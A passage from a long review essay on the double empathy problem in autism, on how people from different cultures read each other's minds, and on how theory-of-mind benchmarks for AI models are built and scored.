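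Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre's *Diversity in Social Intelligence Replication Project* reports no difference in information transfer between single-neurotype and mixed chains, and acknowledges that this contrasts with the earlier finding. The University of Edinburgh's press statement, *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate*, gives the number of participants as 311 and presents the results as confirming the smaller study. The results confirm only part of that study. All-autistic chains again matched all-non-autistic ones, but mixed chains no longer showed the loss of information that had been the evidence for a mismatch.

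The half that did replicate is evidence against the idea that autistic people are poor communicators in general, but it is less informative about mentalizing. Crompton and colleagues deliberately wrote a story with no inherently social content. Someone could retell a bear's adventures accurately without working out what the listener wants, and still miss the hint in a remark like "I have an early start tomorrow."

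### A puzzle and a set of abstract figures

In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) used chains to pass on a skill instead of a story. The first person watched a video of a researcher folding a Rubik's Twist, a toy made of 24 connected wedges, into a dog. After a minute's practice, they had three minutes to show the second person how to do it. The second person then practised and showed the third. The score was the percentage of wedges in the right position. The study had 310 adults in 54 chains, 18 of each type, and half of the mixed chains began with an autistic person.

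Scores fell by about 3.4 percentage points per step, so the chains lost information. But mixed chains did no worse than the others. They scored an estimated 6.7 points higher than the non-autistic chains, and the autistic chains scored 8.7 points higher than the non-autistic chains, though both differences could be chance. The standard error implies that the true difference between mixed and non-autistic chains is probably between about 2 points worse and 16 points better for the mixed chains, so a large disadvantage is unlikely. Telling people whether their partner was autistic had no significant effect on scores either.

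Wilks and colleagues also asked participants how well they thought they had done. They had expected people in autistic chains to rate themselves lower and to judge their own performance less accurately, but found neither. One weakness of the task is that participants could find the right shape by trial and error, so the score partly measures skill with puzzles. Participants are unlikely to guess the events of the bear story.

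*Communication Efficiency in Autism is Unaffected by Neurotype Match*, a preprint, tested whether people understand others of their own neurotype more quickly. Working in pairs, 62 adults put abstract figures in the right order over several rounds. Pairs usually speed up at such tasks as they settle on shorter names for the figures, such as "the skater" instead of "the one like a skater with one arm out". Each participant did the task once with a partner of their own neurotype and once with a partner of the other. All the pairs became more efficient, but same-neurotype pairs were not more efficient than mixed ones.

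### Why the mixed chains stopped losing more

Wilks and colleagues suggest that mixed pairs do better when a task depends less on words. Autistic and non-autistic people may differ in how literally they speak, how often they say "um" and how much feedback they give as listeners, but these differences matter little when one person can watch the other's hands. This explanation is plausible for the puzzle, but it can't account for the story replication, which was as verbal as the original.

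The Edinburgh team thinks the most likely explanation is that the new sample varied more in age, gender and nationality. Two autistic people who differ in all these ways may have little more in common than an autistic and a non-autistic person do. Wilks and colleagues found some support for this in the puzzle data, where the mix of people in a chain explained more of the variation in scores than the type of chain did. But their results did not change when they adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity and IQ. The researchers had also arranged each chain by age and kept people of the same gender together where they could, which should have limited these mismatches.

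The team also mentions small changes in method, such as shorter chains and not telling everyone their partners' neurotype. In 2020, Crompton and colleagues had guessed that the penalty for mixed chains would be larger if people didn't know their partners' neurotype. The replication didn't tell a third of its groups and still found no difference overall.

Chance is a simpler explanation. With only three chains of each type, two poor starts could produce much of the 2020 difference. The 2025 study had 18 chains of each type, which gives a far more reliable estimate. If a penalty appears only in small samples of similar people, it probably explains little of the trouble autistic people have in ordinary life, where the people they meet are at least as varied as the 2025 participants.

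The puzzle study should not count as a second, independent failure to replicate. It used the same three sites and the same number of chains as the first, with one fewer participant, so the participants were probably largely the same people doing another task on the same visit. The work with abstract figures looks more independent but is smaller.

These results count against both versions of mutual misreading. Even the version based on practice implies that non-autistic people communicate worse with autistic people than with each other, so the mixed chains should have lost more information than the non-autistic ones. They apparently did not for plain facts and simple instructions. Mixed groups could still communicate worse when using hints, jokes or complaints, which these tasks did not test.

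### Getting on with each other

Mixed pairs seem to enjoy their conversations less. After the 2020 chains, participants rated each exchange from 0 to 100 for ease, enjoyment, success, friendliness and lack of awkwardness, and the researchers added up the five ratings as a measure of rapport. In *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, Rifai, Fletcher-Watson and colleagues (2022) compared these totals with how long partners in the videos looked at each other's faces and how often the listener nodded or made a sound like "mm-hm".

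| | Non-autistic pairs | Mixed pairs | Autistic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport, out of 500 | 406 | 333 | 375 |
| Time spent looking at each other | 19% | 8% | 11% |
| Listener signals per minute | 13.6 | 8.8 | 7.5 |

Autistic pairs gave the fewest listener signals, such as nods and "mm-hm"s, yet their rapport was well above that of mixed pairs and not significantly below that of non-autistic pairs. An observer who judged rapport by counting nods would therefore misjudge them. Rifai and colleagues suggest that autistic people rely less on these signals, but the evidence is tentative because there were fewer than 20 pairs of each kind. Non-autistic pairs who looked at each other more tended to have higher rapport (r = 0.45). The correlation was almost as high in mixed pairs (0.41), though it narrowly missed significance, and it was 0.21 in autistic pairs. The number of nods and "mm-hm"s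 did not predict rapport in any kind of pair.

Two later findings are consistent with this. In the replication project, people who moved in time with each other tended to report better rapport, and Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre describes this link as stronger in non-autistic conversations. *Turn-Taking Transitions in Conversations Among Autistic–Autistic, Non-Autistic–Non-Autistic, and Mixed-Neurotype Adult Pairs* (2026) examined the timing of talk while pairs worked on tangrams, puzzles made of flat geometric pieces. Only autistic pairs switched speakers without a gap more often than expected. So autistic pairs may be well coordinated in ways that counting eye contact and nods would not detect.

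Autistic people may bear more of the discomfort in mixed pairs. In the 2020 videos, non-autistic partners in mixed pairs rated rapport at 374 on average, about 32 points lower than in same-neurotype pairs. Autistic partners rated it at 290, about 85 points lower. Each mixed-pair average comes from only nine ratings, though. *Neurotype-Matching, but Not Being Autistic, Influences Self and Observer Ratings* (2020) also found lower rapport in mixed pairs but detected no difference between the two sides, although with only 12 people on each side, it could easily have missed one.

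A group task in the replication project gave a clearer answer. Participants spent five minutes building a tower together and then rated how it had gone. Autistic participants reported lower rapport with non-autistic people than with other autistic people, while non-autistic participants reported about the same rapport with both. *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* also reports that all-autistic groups found the task friendlier and more enjoyable than mixed groups did, whichever neurotype was in the majority, although overall rapport scores did not differ significantly. If this holds up, a non-autistic person may leave a mixed conversation thinking it went fine, unaware that the autistic person found it hard.

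Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) reports that mixed pairs in the story replication also had lower rapport, but passed on as much of the story as other pairs. In 2020, Crompton and colleagues wondered whether poor rapport caused the loss of details. It now seems that people can find an exchange awkward and still get the facts across. This may not hold for long outside the laboratory, where people can cut an awkward conversation short or avoid the next one.

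Participants in every type of group enjoyed the exchange more when they knew whether their partner was autistic. This included people who learned that their partner was not autistic, so the benefit can't come only from making allowances for autism. Perhaps people relax when they have some idea of who they are about to meet. But these participants had signed up for research on autistic communication, and an employer or a stranger may react less kindly to learning that someone is autistic.

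### How mixed conversations look from outside

Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023), in *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, showed 102 non-autistic students videos of five-minute conversations between strangers getting to know each other. The students did not know who was autistic. On a scale from 1 to 8, they rated the smoothness of non-autistic pairs at 5.13, autistic pairs at 4.72 and mixed pairs at 4.60.

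Jones and colleagues conclude that observers can detect the double empathy problem, because mixed pairs scored lowest. But the ratings of mixed and autistic pairs did not differ significantly on any measure. The student observers clearly preferred conversations between two non-autistic people, which the deficit account would also predict.

Observers rated individual autistic speakers as more awkward and less likeable, trustworthy and intelligent than non-autistic speakers, whoever they were talking to. Observers also rated all speakers' intelligence lower than the speakers' conversation partners did, by 0.31 points on a four-point scale for non-autistic speakers and 0.56 for autistic speakers. The gap for likeability was similar. Talking to an autistic person for five minutes may therefore leave a better impression than watching one, but Jones and colleagues did not design the study to test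 this, and people may also be more generous about someone they have just met in person.

Observers could tell roughly which conversations had felt smooth or awkward to the participants, but not which ones the participants had enjoyed. This is a reason to be cautious about research that uses outside judges to decide whether an autistic person's conversation went well.

### The case against the double empathy problem, and the replies

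Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that the idea fails before it reaches the experiments. A good theory in psychology has what they call a strong derivation chain, in which a clear concept leads to a valid measure, which leads to a prediction that data could contradict. They think the double empathy problem is weak at every step. Researchers use the name for several different things, including empathy, mentalizing, rapport and passing on information, so a result about one seems to support claims about the others.

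Livingston and colleagues explain the argument for general readers in The Conversation's *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us*. They write that many experiments on double empathy do not measure empathy, and that supporters cite other studies that were not designed to test the theory. Much of the remaining evidence is people's own reports of how an interaction felt. They also worry about how the theory is used in practice, because some doctors and researchers already claim that health professionals are generally unable to understand patients with social difficulties. Livingston and colleagues see no reliable evidence for that claim and advise against applying the theory until it is stronger.

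The chain studies support much of this criticism. The 2020 study measured memory for a story about a bear, although its result seemed to show that mismatched people fail to understand each other. When the loss of details disappeared but the lower rapport remained, supporters could still say that the theory had survived, because it had never specified which of the two it was about. Livingston and colleagues also object that spending time with different people can increase empathy, which they say the theory does not predict. This objection is weaker, because the practice-based version of the theory does predict this increase, and Milton's original argument suggests it too.

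Livingston and colleagues fault the double empathy problem for lacking a recognized definition of empathy. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that the deficit account would fail by the same standard, since an earlier review by Bollen found 31 different definitions of empathy in autism research. Measures of empathy can also be flawed. If a questionnaire treats eye contact or a typical facial expression as a sign of empathy, autistic people will score low because they are autistic, and researchers will find a deficit that they built into the test.

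This is a fair point about double standards, and it should make people less confident in the deficit account. But it doesn't strengthen the evidence for the double empathy problem, since both theories could be poorly supported. Bollen and van Grunsven add that if the evidence for both theories is equally weak, we should choose between them on ethical grounds, because the belief that autistic people lack empathy has helped to justify dehumanizing descriptions and harmful treatments. That is a good reason to be careful about what clinicians and teachers say and do, but it isn't evidence about whether a non-autistic listener will misunderstand an autistic speaker.

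They also argue that trouble between two autistic people doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. Autistic people grow up under non-autistic norms and may keep masking, or hiding their natural style, even with each other. This could well be true. But if researchers treat an advantage in autistic pairs as support for the theory and attribute the lack of one to masking, then no result in autistic pairs can count against the theory unless they measure masking separately. LaCroix makes the same complaint about the deficit account.

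*Double Empathy On Stage* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026) describes a 2026 keynote in which Milton responded that the idea came from sociological theory rather than psychological science, and agreed that it needs refining. A sociological idea can be useful without predicting scores on a memory task, for example by drawing attention to who gets blamed for a misunderstanding. Milton described research on misunderstandings within families in which non-autistic relatives blamed the autistic person, while the autistic person considered both sides. But clinicians and employers who use the idea to predict who will understand whom need the kind of evidence that Livingston and colleagues are asking for.

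### Pressure to act like the majority

In *All the workplace is a stage*, Reed and Vogus (2026) turn the argument about masking into a testable proposal. They suggest that neurodivergent people, meaning those whose neurotype differs from the majority's, learn to perform the majority's social style because breaking its rules has had bad consequences for them. They can keep doing this even with other neurodivergent people. Two people may then misunderstand each other because each is performing to a different idea of what is expected.

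Their example comes from Reed's working life. Reed, who is autistic, met an autistic colleague to find out why a data dashboard was wrong. She had learned that meetings go better if she starts with friendly small talk. He was under pressure, gave one-word answers and went straight to the problem. She took him to be dismissive. He may have found her questions inefficient and accusing, though Reed and Vogus say this is a guess.

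One meeting can't show how common this is, and small talk before a deadline annoys plenty of non-autistic people too. The proposal also fits the chain experiments poorly, since the autistic chains worked well and autistic participants preferred learning from other autistic people. It may apply better to offices, where a bad impression can lose someone a promotion, than to laboratories, where it has no such consequences. Reed and Vogus suggest experiments that change the stated norms and then measure understanding. If they are right, relaxing the norms should help two autistic colleagues as well as a mixed pair. They accept that if autistic pairs still misunderstand each other when there is little pressure to follow the norms, researchers should first look for another explanation, such as general anxiety or different sensory needs.

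### Who the experiments leave out

Almost all of this research is on autistic people who speak fluently and do well on IQ tests. The autistic participants in the 2020 chains had an average IQ of 116 and an average age at diagnosis of about 31. Those in the puzzle study also had an average IQ of 116, six points above the non-autistic group's, and only 15% of them were men. Jones and colleagues used only male speakers, and the autistic men they recruited all had an IQ of at least 90. Both chain studies excluded people diagnosed with social anxiety, who might find a conversation with a stranger hardest.

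None of this shows how well people communicate with an autistic person who has an intellectual disability or speaks little. Crompton and colleagues say they don't know whether their results would apply to people with intellectual disability. A story-retelling task excludes anyone who can't retell a story. Some people with little speech communicate in other ways, and Milton's keynote mentioned the argument that their movements can be a form of language. Misreading may be most frequent and most serious for this group, because a carer who guesses wrong about pain or fear may get no verbal correction. Research could start with a task like the folding puzzle, which one person can teach another largely by showing.

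The experiments also divide people only into autistic and non-autistic. Reed and Vogus hypothesize that a conversation between, for example, an autistic person and someone with ADHD would have much the same difficulties as one between an autistic and a non-autistic person. Everyone in the chains spoke English at a native level and took part in Britain or Texas. The triangle films produced different results in Japan, so the findings from the chains may not carry over to other languages and cultures.

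## Reading the minds of people from another culture

People have an in-group advantage when they read members of their own culture or neurotype more accurately than members of another. Autistic people did not reliably show this advantage when reading other autistic people. Several experiments have found that people read members of their own culture more accurately, but the advantage is usually small, and it did not appear in the experiment with the most trustworthy answer key.

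### Photographs of eyes and matched stories

In the popular test that uses photographs of eyes, people choose the word that best describes what each person pictured is thinking or feeling. All 36 photographs in the standard version are of white faces, according to *Sex and age differences in “theory of mind” across 57 countries* (2022). In *Cross-cultural reading the mind in the eyes*, Adams, Rule and colleagues (2010) tested native Japanese and white American participants on eyes from both cultures. Each group did better with eyes from its own culture. When participants read those eyes, brain scans of both groups also showed more activity in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in perceiving other people's gaze and movement.

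The difficulty may partly be in reading faces rather than minds, since people often process faces of their own race more easily. The effect also doesn't appear with every pair of groups. The 57-country paper cites an experiment in which scores did not differ between white and Black faces, whatever the participant's race.

Researchers have found the same advantage for emotions expressed through posture, tone of voice and wordless sounds. *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* (2013) gives two possible causes. People may try harder to read members of their own group, or each culture may have its own way of expressing a feeling, like a dialect. The dialect explanation resembles the blunt-message model.

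Written stories depend much less on faces. For *Cultural effects on mindreading*, Perez-Zapata, Slaughter and Henry (2016) wrote pairs of stories with the same plot, one set in Australia and one in Chile. In one Australian story, Simon, who always lies, has hidden his brother Jim's cricket bat. Simon tells Jim it is under the bed, and the reader has to explain why Jim will look in the cupboard. In the Chilean version, Rodrigo has hidden Matias's soccer shoes. Control stories had the same kinds of setting but needed no mentalizing. In one, the reader has to explain why only the taller of two boys could go on a ride with a height limit.

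The researchers randomly assigned 120 Australian and 108 Chilean students to read stories about their own culture or the other one. Everyone read eight mentalizing stories and eight control stories in their own language. Each answer earned up to two points, for a maximum of 16 for each kind of story.

| Readers | Mentalizing, own culture | Mentalizing, other culture | Control, own culture | Control, other culture |
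|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 14.41 | 13.45 | 13.83 | 13.78 |
| Chilean | 13.16 | 12.32 | 11.72 | 12.16 |

Australians and Chileans both scored almost a point lower on mentalizing stories about the other culture, a difference of roughly 0.5 standard deviations for Australians and 0.4 for Chileans. Neither group scored significantly lower on the other culture's control stories, so unfamiliar names and places can't easily explain the drop. This is probably the best-controlled evidence of people from two cultures misreading each other.

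It is less clear what kind of failure the drop reflects. Matias reasons exactly as Jim does, so an Australian can get full marks without knowing anything about Chile. The blunt-message model doesn't explain the drop, because it applies only when two groups express themselves differently.

Readers may have understood foreign characters but mentioned their thoughts less often, which would have lowered their scores. A reader who wrote that Matias knows Rodrigo lies got two points, while one who wrote only that Rodrigo is a big liar got one, though both may have understood the story equally well. Lack of effort seems a less likely explanation, at least for the Australians, who took slightly longer over the Chilean mentalizing stories and still scored lower.

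Perez-Zapata and colleagues prefer the explanation that people from the same culture share a sense of what is relevant in a situation. This is the relevance theory account of conversation again, and it probably applies better to conversations than to stories with identical plots. The researchers call the effects relatively small, but suggest that small errors and delays could add up over a long interaction until each person finds the other inscrutable.

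### Familiarity, similarity, threat and prejudice

If unfamiliarity causes the in-group advantage, people should read the minds of a group they live alongside better than those of a distant one. Turkey is a useful place to test this because many Syrians live there and few Norwegians do. *In two minds* (Ekerim-Akbulut, Selçuk and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 354 Turkish participants to infer the mental states of Turkish, Syrian or Norwegian characters. Participants were most accurate about Turks, and their accuracy about Syrians and Norwegians did not differ.

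Familiarity explains the results of an experiment with Turkish children aged about 11 or 12 even less well. *The Capricious Nature of Theory of Mind* (Gönültaş, Selçuk and colleagues, 2020) used four mentalizing stories and four general reasoning stories about Turks, Syrians living in Turkey or Northern Europeans. The children reasoned equally well about all three groups in the general stories, but in the mentalizing stories they were least accurate about Syrians, the foreign group living nearest to them.

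Attitudes may explain part of this. Children who were more prejudiced, or who saw the other group as a threat to things like jobs and safety, were less accurate. The adults who saw Syrians or Norwegians as less similar to Turks read their minds less accurately. These adults were even less accurate with Syrian characters if they were also prejudiced and less educated, and with Norwegian characters if they also felt more threatened.

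These are correlations, so they don't show that prejudice makes people worse at mentalizing. People may instead come to dislike a group because they can't make sense of its behaviour. The adult results also depend on combinations of several attitudes, and such results are harder to replicate than a simple difference in averages. Someone can live near a group without knowing its members, and a Turkish child may hear about Syrians mostly from other people.

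Payne, Bird and Catmur (2025), in *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, studied groups divided by opinion rather than culture. They showed American participants a real person's response to one survey statement, such as one about the superiority of that person's own gender, and asked them to predict the person's response to another. The correct answer was the person's actual response in the survey. The person counted as out-group if the participant disagreed with them about the first statement.

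Payne and colleagues describe earlier research in which people were as willing to think about out-group minds as in-group ones, but were less accurate about out-group minds while remaining highly confident. This suggests that they lacked knowledge of the other group rather than motivation. But someone who assumes that others share their opinions will be right more often about people who agree with them, so part of the greater accuracy about in-group minds may not reflect any insight into them.

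In the 2025 experiments, participants who learned the right answers for some people did not get better at predicting the views of others in the same group. They improved only when the feedback was about the person whose views they predicted next. This fits the idea that a person's own habits are more informative than their group, at least when the group is varied.

### When one group reads everyone better

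In most of these experiments, the test's designers decide the right answer. In *How accurately can other people infer your thoughts*, Valanides, Sheppard and Mitchell (2017) used a task in which the right answer depends on a recorded fact. Each of 28 students, 14 British and 14 Greek or Cypriot, sat alone at a laptop. The screen showed the word "pride", "excitement", "shame" or "guilt", and the student spent 30 seconds thinking about a time they had felt that emotion intensely. The webcam secretly filmed them.

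This produced 112 silent videos. Another 16 British and 16 Mediterranean students, most of them Greek Cypriots, watched all of them and guessed which word had been on the screen. Because the researchers had chosen the words, they could check the guesses without relying on a consensus or the filmed person's own account. The method assumes that the people filmed followed the instruction, but someone who couldn't recall a proud moment may have spent the 30 seconds thinking about something else.

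British and Mediterranean observers could both tell positive memories from negative ones better than chance, but they could not tell pride from excitement or shame from guilt. Mediterranean observers were more accurate than British observers (p = 0.03). Whether the person in the video was British or Mediterranean made no detectable difference, and neither group was better at reading people from its own culture.

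Familiarity doesn't explain this well. All the observers lived in Britain, so the Mediterranean students had practice with both groups. That practice could have made them as good as the British at reading British people, but it doesn't explain why they were better. A separate panel of ten British raters found the British and Mediterranean people in the videos equally expressive.

Valanides and colleagues suggest that a collectivist upbringing, which emphasizes concern for others and the group, trains people to attend to other minds. Mediterranean observers scored higher on a collectivism questionnaire, and collectivism correlated with accuracy at 0.86. Such a high correlation calls for caution, because random error in questionnaires and behavioural tests usually keeps correlations between them much lower.

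With only 16 observers in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The published statistics imply a Mediterranean advantage of about 0.8 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 1.5. The study could also have missed an in-group advantage as small as the one in the Australian and Chilean stories. The Mediterranean students had chosen to study abroad while the British students were at home, so the two groups may have differed in more than culture. Valanides and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

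Collectivism may also be too broad to explain the result. Lavelle (2019), in *The impact of culture on mindreading*, points out that Chinese and Iranian families both value harmony, but Chinese parents tend to discipline a disobedient child firmly, while Iranian mothers often say nothing, to avoid conflict and show self-control. Children in the two countries would get different practice at working out what a parent feels, though both cultures count as collectivist.

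*The influence of in-groups and out-groups on the theory-of-mind processing* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also found that one group did better overall. The study compared Han and Uygur students at colleges in Xi'an, China. Han people are China's majority, and Uygurs are a mostly Muslim minority with their own language. In the first experiment, 98 students saw containers with expected or unexpected contents, such as a piggy bank full of beans, then said what someone with a typical Han or Uygur name would have thought was inside before seeing the contents. In the second, 104 students used a person's gaze and expression and a written clue to work out what that person was thinking about or liked.

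In the first experiment, both groups responded faster to members of their own group. Only Uygur students made fewer errors about their own group, and only when the contents were unexpected. In the second experiment, students made fewer errors about their own group. This is some evidence that each group is better at reading the minds of its own members, although several of the published p-values do not match the statistics reported with them.

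Han students were faster and more accurate than Uygur students in both experiments. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Uygur students may be more impulsive, but they did not measure impulsiveness. A simpler explanation is that the tests were in Mandarin, the first language of the Han students and a second language for the Uygur students. They accept that language may have mattered, and cite an experiment with the container task in which Chinese and Western participants each used their own language and performed similarly.

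Language could also explain part of the Han students' in-group advantage in the first experiment. Anyone would expect a piggy bank to contain coins, whether their name is Han or Uygur, so a slower answer may only mean that the name took longer to read. Perez-Zapata and colleagues could check for this with their control stories, but Zhu and colleagues did not report a similar comparison.

### When intentions matter

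People can also agree about what someone intended and still disagree about how much it matters. In an experiment led by the anthropologist Clark Barrett, people in ten societies judged acts such as a man taking someone else's bag from a market because it looked like his own. People in Los Angeles and other Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies thought a reasonable mistake removed nearly all the blame, but people in most of the other societies did not. In some places, people blamed a man who put insecticide in a water supply about as much when he believed it was safe as when he knew it was poison.

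The harsher judges may have understood what the man believed and still thought that someone handling a community's water should have checked, so their harsh judgments don't show that they misunderstood him. A visitor who says "I didn't mean to" and finds that it changes nothing may feel misunderstood when the disagreement is about responsibility.

Some researchers have proposed that societies differ in how "mind-minded" they are, meaning how much weight they give to mental states in moral judgements generally. Some evidence seems to support this. One review of historical ethnographies found that 16 of the 38 societies with relevant records had strict liability rules, which set the same penalty for a harm whatever the person intended. Some Pacific societies also have a norm of treating other minds as unknowable. In legal disputes among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, for example, people argue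 that only God could know why someone broke a rule.

Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue that this evidence shows differences between situations rather than between kinds of society. In Madagascar, many people believe that incest brings disaster whether or not the couple knew they were related. But the same people distinguish carefully between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident, which calls for an apology and compensation, and on purpose, which leads to a village assembly and extra damages. Ku Waru parents talk to their children about lying much more than North American parents. Their norm seems to reflect suspicion about what people say they intended rather than a lack of interest in intentions.

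Americans ignore intentions in some situations too. The owner of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does, and a driver who didn't notice the speed limit still gets a fine. American college students assign more liability for a truck hitting a cyclist if the trip was for business. According to Barrett and Saxe, intentions matter less in many societies when the accused is a group, when the act is inherently dangerous or breaks a taboo about food or sex, and when the aim is to restore peace rather than express outrage. American courts separate these aims by awarding compensation for losses and punitive damages for bad conduct.

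Barrett and Saxe argue convincingly against the claim that some societies disregard mental states altogether. Every society in the ten-society experiment excused some acts because of the person's reasons, such as self-defence. They are less convincing about how much of the variation comes from context. The effect of intentions varied about as much between societies as between types of act, so culture and context look equally important on that comparison. They also point to a statistical effect about twice as large, which they take as evidence for context. But that effect measures how harshly different societies judge different acts, whatever the intention, so it is weak evidence of how much weight people give to intentions.

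Cultures also differ in how often people mention mental states when explaining what someone did. Lavelle describes a comparison of newspaper reports about two mass shootings in the United States, one by a Chinese student and one by an Irish-American postal worker. American papers wrote about the killers' tempers and mental instability, while Chinese-language papers wrote more about their relationships and the pressures on them. In another comparison, Hindu adults in India used circumstances to explain people's behaviour more often than American adults did.

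Someone who explains an act by circumstances may still have inferred what the person doing it wanted. Lavelle cites evidence that people attribute mental states to others without being aware of it. Some tests give extra marks for mentioning what a character knows or feels. A reader used to explaining behaviour by social roles and circumstances could score lower on these tests because of their style of explanation, and a researcher could mistake the lower score for worse mentalizing.

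### Which failures run both ways

| Groups | Who read whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese and white Americans | Each group read both | Each read its own group's eyes better |
| Australians and Chileans | Each group read both | Each did slightly better with its own group |
| Han and Uygur students | Each group read both | Some in-group advantage on each side; Han students better overall, perhaps because of language |
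| British and Mediterranean students | Each group read both | Mediterranean students better with both; no in-group advantage found |
| Turks, Syrians and Norwegians | Only Turks read the others | Turks worse with both other groups |

The tests on which each culture had trouble reading the other all used photographs, invented characters or simple puzzles. Of the studies here, only the British and Mediterranean experiment compared cultures using real people's spontaneous behaviour and an independently known answer, and it found a one-sided difference. So there is good evidence that people do slightly worse on tests about another culture, but much less evidence that two cultures misread each other's actual thoughts.

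The misreading in the Turkish results could be mutual or one-sided. *The Medusa effect*, a replication report on how people perceive minds in pictures, recommends a balanced design in which every group judges every other. The misreading would be mutual if Syrians in Turkey also read Turkish characters badly. But they have to deal with Turkish employers, officials and neighbours every day, and by Milton's argument about minorities they may have learned to read Turks better than Turks read them.

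## Whose minds do tests of AI theory of mind describe?

Researchers test AI systems for theory of mind much as they test people. They give a language model a short story or an image and ask what someone thinks, wants or feels. The model chooses from about four answers, one of which the researchers have marked as right. Its score is the share of questions on which it picks the marked answer. Researchers call a standard set of these questions a benchmark.

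In a false-belief question like the one about Sally's marble, the story determines the answer. Other questions are more open. *Multi-ToM* (Sadhu, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Tyler, who is disappointed to get a bicycle for his birthday. The model has to say whether he wanted a more expensive present, a different colour, something more personal, or a computer or a new game. Nothing in the story points to any of these, so the right answer is the one the question's writers chose.

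### Who decides which answer is right

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 8,513 items covering 46 kinds of task, most of them from psychology. The team wrote sample items, and the language model GPT-5.1 produced many more like them. Then 42 graduate students in philosophy and AI checked the answers. The team revised or threw out items where the students disagreed with GPT-5.1. Tong and colleagues note that a model's accuracy therefore also measures how often it agrees with these annotators.

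Throwing out disputed items makes a test more consistent, but it also removes situations that reasonable people read differently, where misreading is most likely. The annotators are often a narrow group. *Mind the Motions* (2025), a body-language benchmark drawn mainly from Western sources, was annotated by four doctoral candidates in clinical psychology and five other graduate students.

Suppose a test consists of all the blunt messages from the invented population of blunt and polite writers, and raters from the majority label each one hostile or plain. They put the probability of hostility at 0.53, so they label every message hostile. A model that always answers "hostile" scores 100%, but it is wrong about 441 of the 931 blunt messages from majority writers and about 72 of the 82 from minority writers. Nobody could discover this from the score, because the raters made the same mistakes.

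### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared several language models with 1,907 people on questions about false beliefs, irony, hints and social blunders. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 matched or beat people on most of the tests. It did worse at recognizing social blunders, apparently because it was too cautious about drawing conclusions. Small changes to a story could also make models of that period fail. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) cite an experiment in which GPT-4o scored 9% on false-belief stories chosen to be difficult. They add that adults sometimes fail altered versions too.

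Scores have risen quickly since then. On CogToM, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max got more than 80% of questions right, while the Llama 2 models of 2023 got about half. On the kinds of task used in earlier benchmarks, many questions are now so easy that nearly all of the 22 models tested answer them correctly. The exception was questions about what another person can perceive, on which the median score was about 20%, worse than guessing among four options.

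Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, found a similar weakness in nine newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model saw a picture of coloured blocks on a table, with a figure called the director on the far side. A screen hid one block from the director but not from the model. If the director asks for the largest block and the largest is behind the screen, the director must mean the largest one they can see.

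Most of the models could work out another person's point of view but then failed to use it. They were right 71% of the time when listing the blocks that the director could see, but only 12% of the time when choosing which block to move. They usually picked the hidden block. Gemini 3.0 Pro chose correctly in all 12 scenes and accounted for all but one of the group's correct choices. When the models had to say what the director could see before choosing, their accuracy rose to 59%. GPT-5.5 went from 0 to 10 correct out of 12, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. The main results come from models answering without step-by-step reasoning, and several did better with it. The test has only 12 scenes, but the gap between listing and choosing is too large to be due to chance.

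Zhang and colleagues also showed the models the standard triangle films that psychologists have used with autistic people. The models' descriptions mentioned intentions less than people's usually do, and their average score was closer to the published average for autistic adults than to the one for non-autistic adults. This resemblance is probably superficial. The models saw 16 frames tiled into one still picture instead of a moving film, and other language models graded their descriptions, whereas people had graded the human ones. The models also did not resemble autistic adults in the blocks task, where their accuracy fell by 59 percentage points between saying what the director could see and acting on it. In earlier experiments with people, the fall was about 44 points for non-autistic adults and 34 for autistic adults.

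### Photographs from many cultures

Al Nazi and colleagues built CulturalToM-VQA to test whether models can infer the mental states of people from a wider range of cultures. It has 5,095 questions, all in English, about 394 photographs of people at rituals, meals, celebrations and other social occasions. Some questions are about what a person is feeling, and others are about false beliefs, indirect remarks, broken social rules or what several people know about one another.

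Writing thousands of such questions by hand is slow and expensive, but questions written entirely by a model may contain invented details or stereotypes. Al Nazi and colleagues therefore split the work between people and GPT-4.1. People chose the photographs and wrote a short summary of each. GPT-4.1 then described the scene, listed emotional and cultural cues, and wrote each question with one right and three wrong answers. Two annotators with a background in cultural studies spent 40 hours preparing and then reviewed the questions. GPT-4.1 wrote 7,092 questions, of which 5,095 passed automatic checks and this review.

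The best of the ten models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got 93.88% right. Human raters got 98% on a sample of the questions. False beliefs were the hardest subject, with scores from 19% to 83%. A photograph can't show how someone came to be mistaken, so the model has to rely on the question's description of what the person knows instead of on the image. Guessing would give 25%, so the lowest scores may partly reflect a simpler problem, such as running out of room before answering. Elsewhere in the experiment, this often happened to InternVL-3.5 when it had to reason step by step within a short word limit, and it scored 32% as a result. With a limit four times as long, it scored 92%.

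The high scores are harder to interpret than the low ones. Al Nazi and colleagues gave three models the questions without the photographs. The table shows the results for one of the three image sets.

| Model | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat (2023) | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 95% | 96% |

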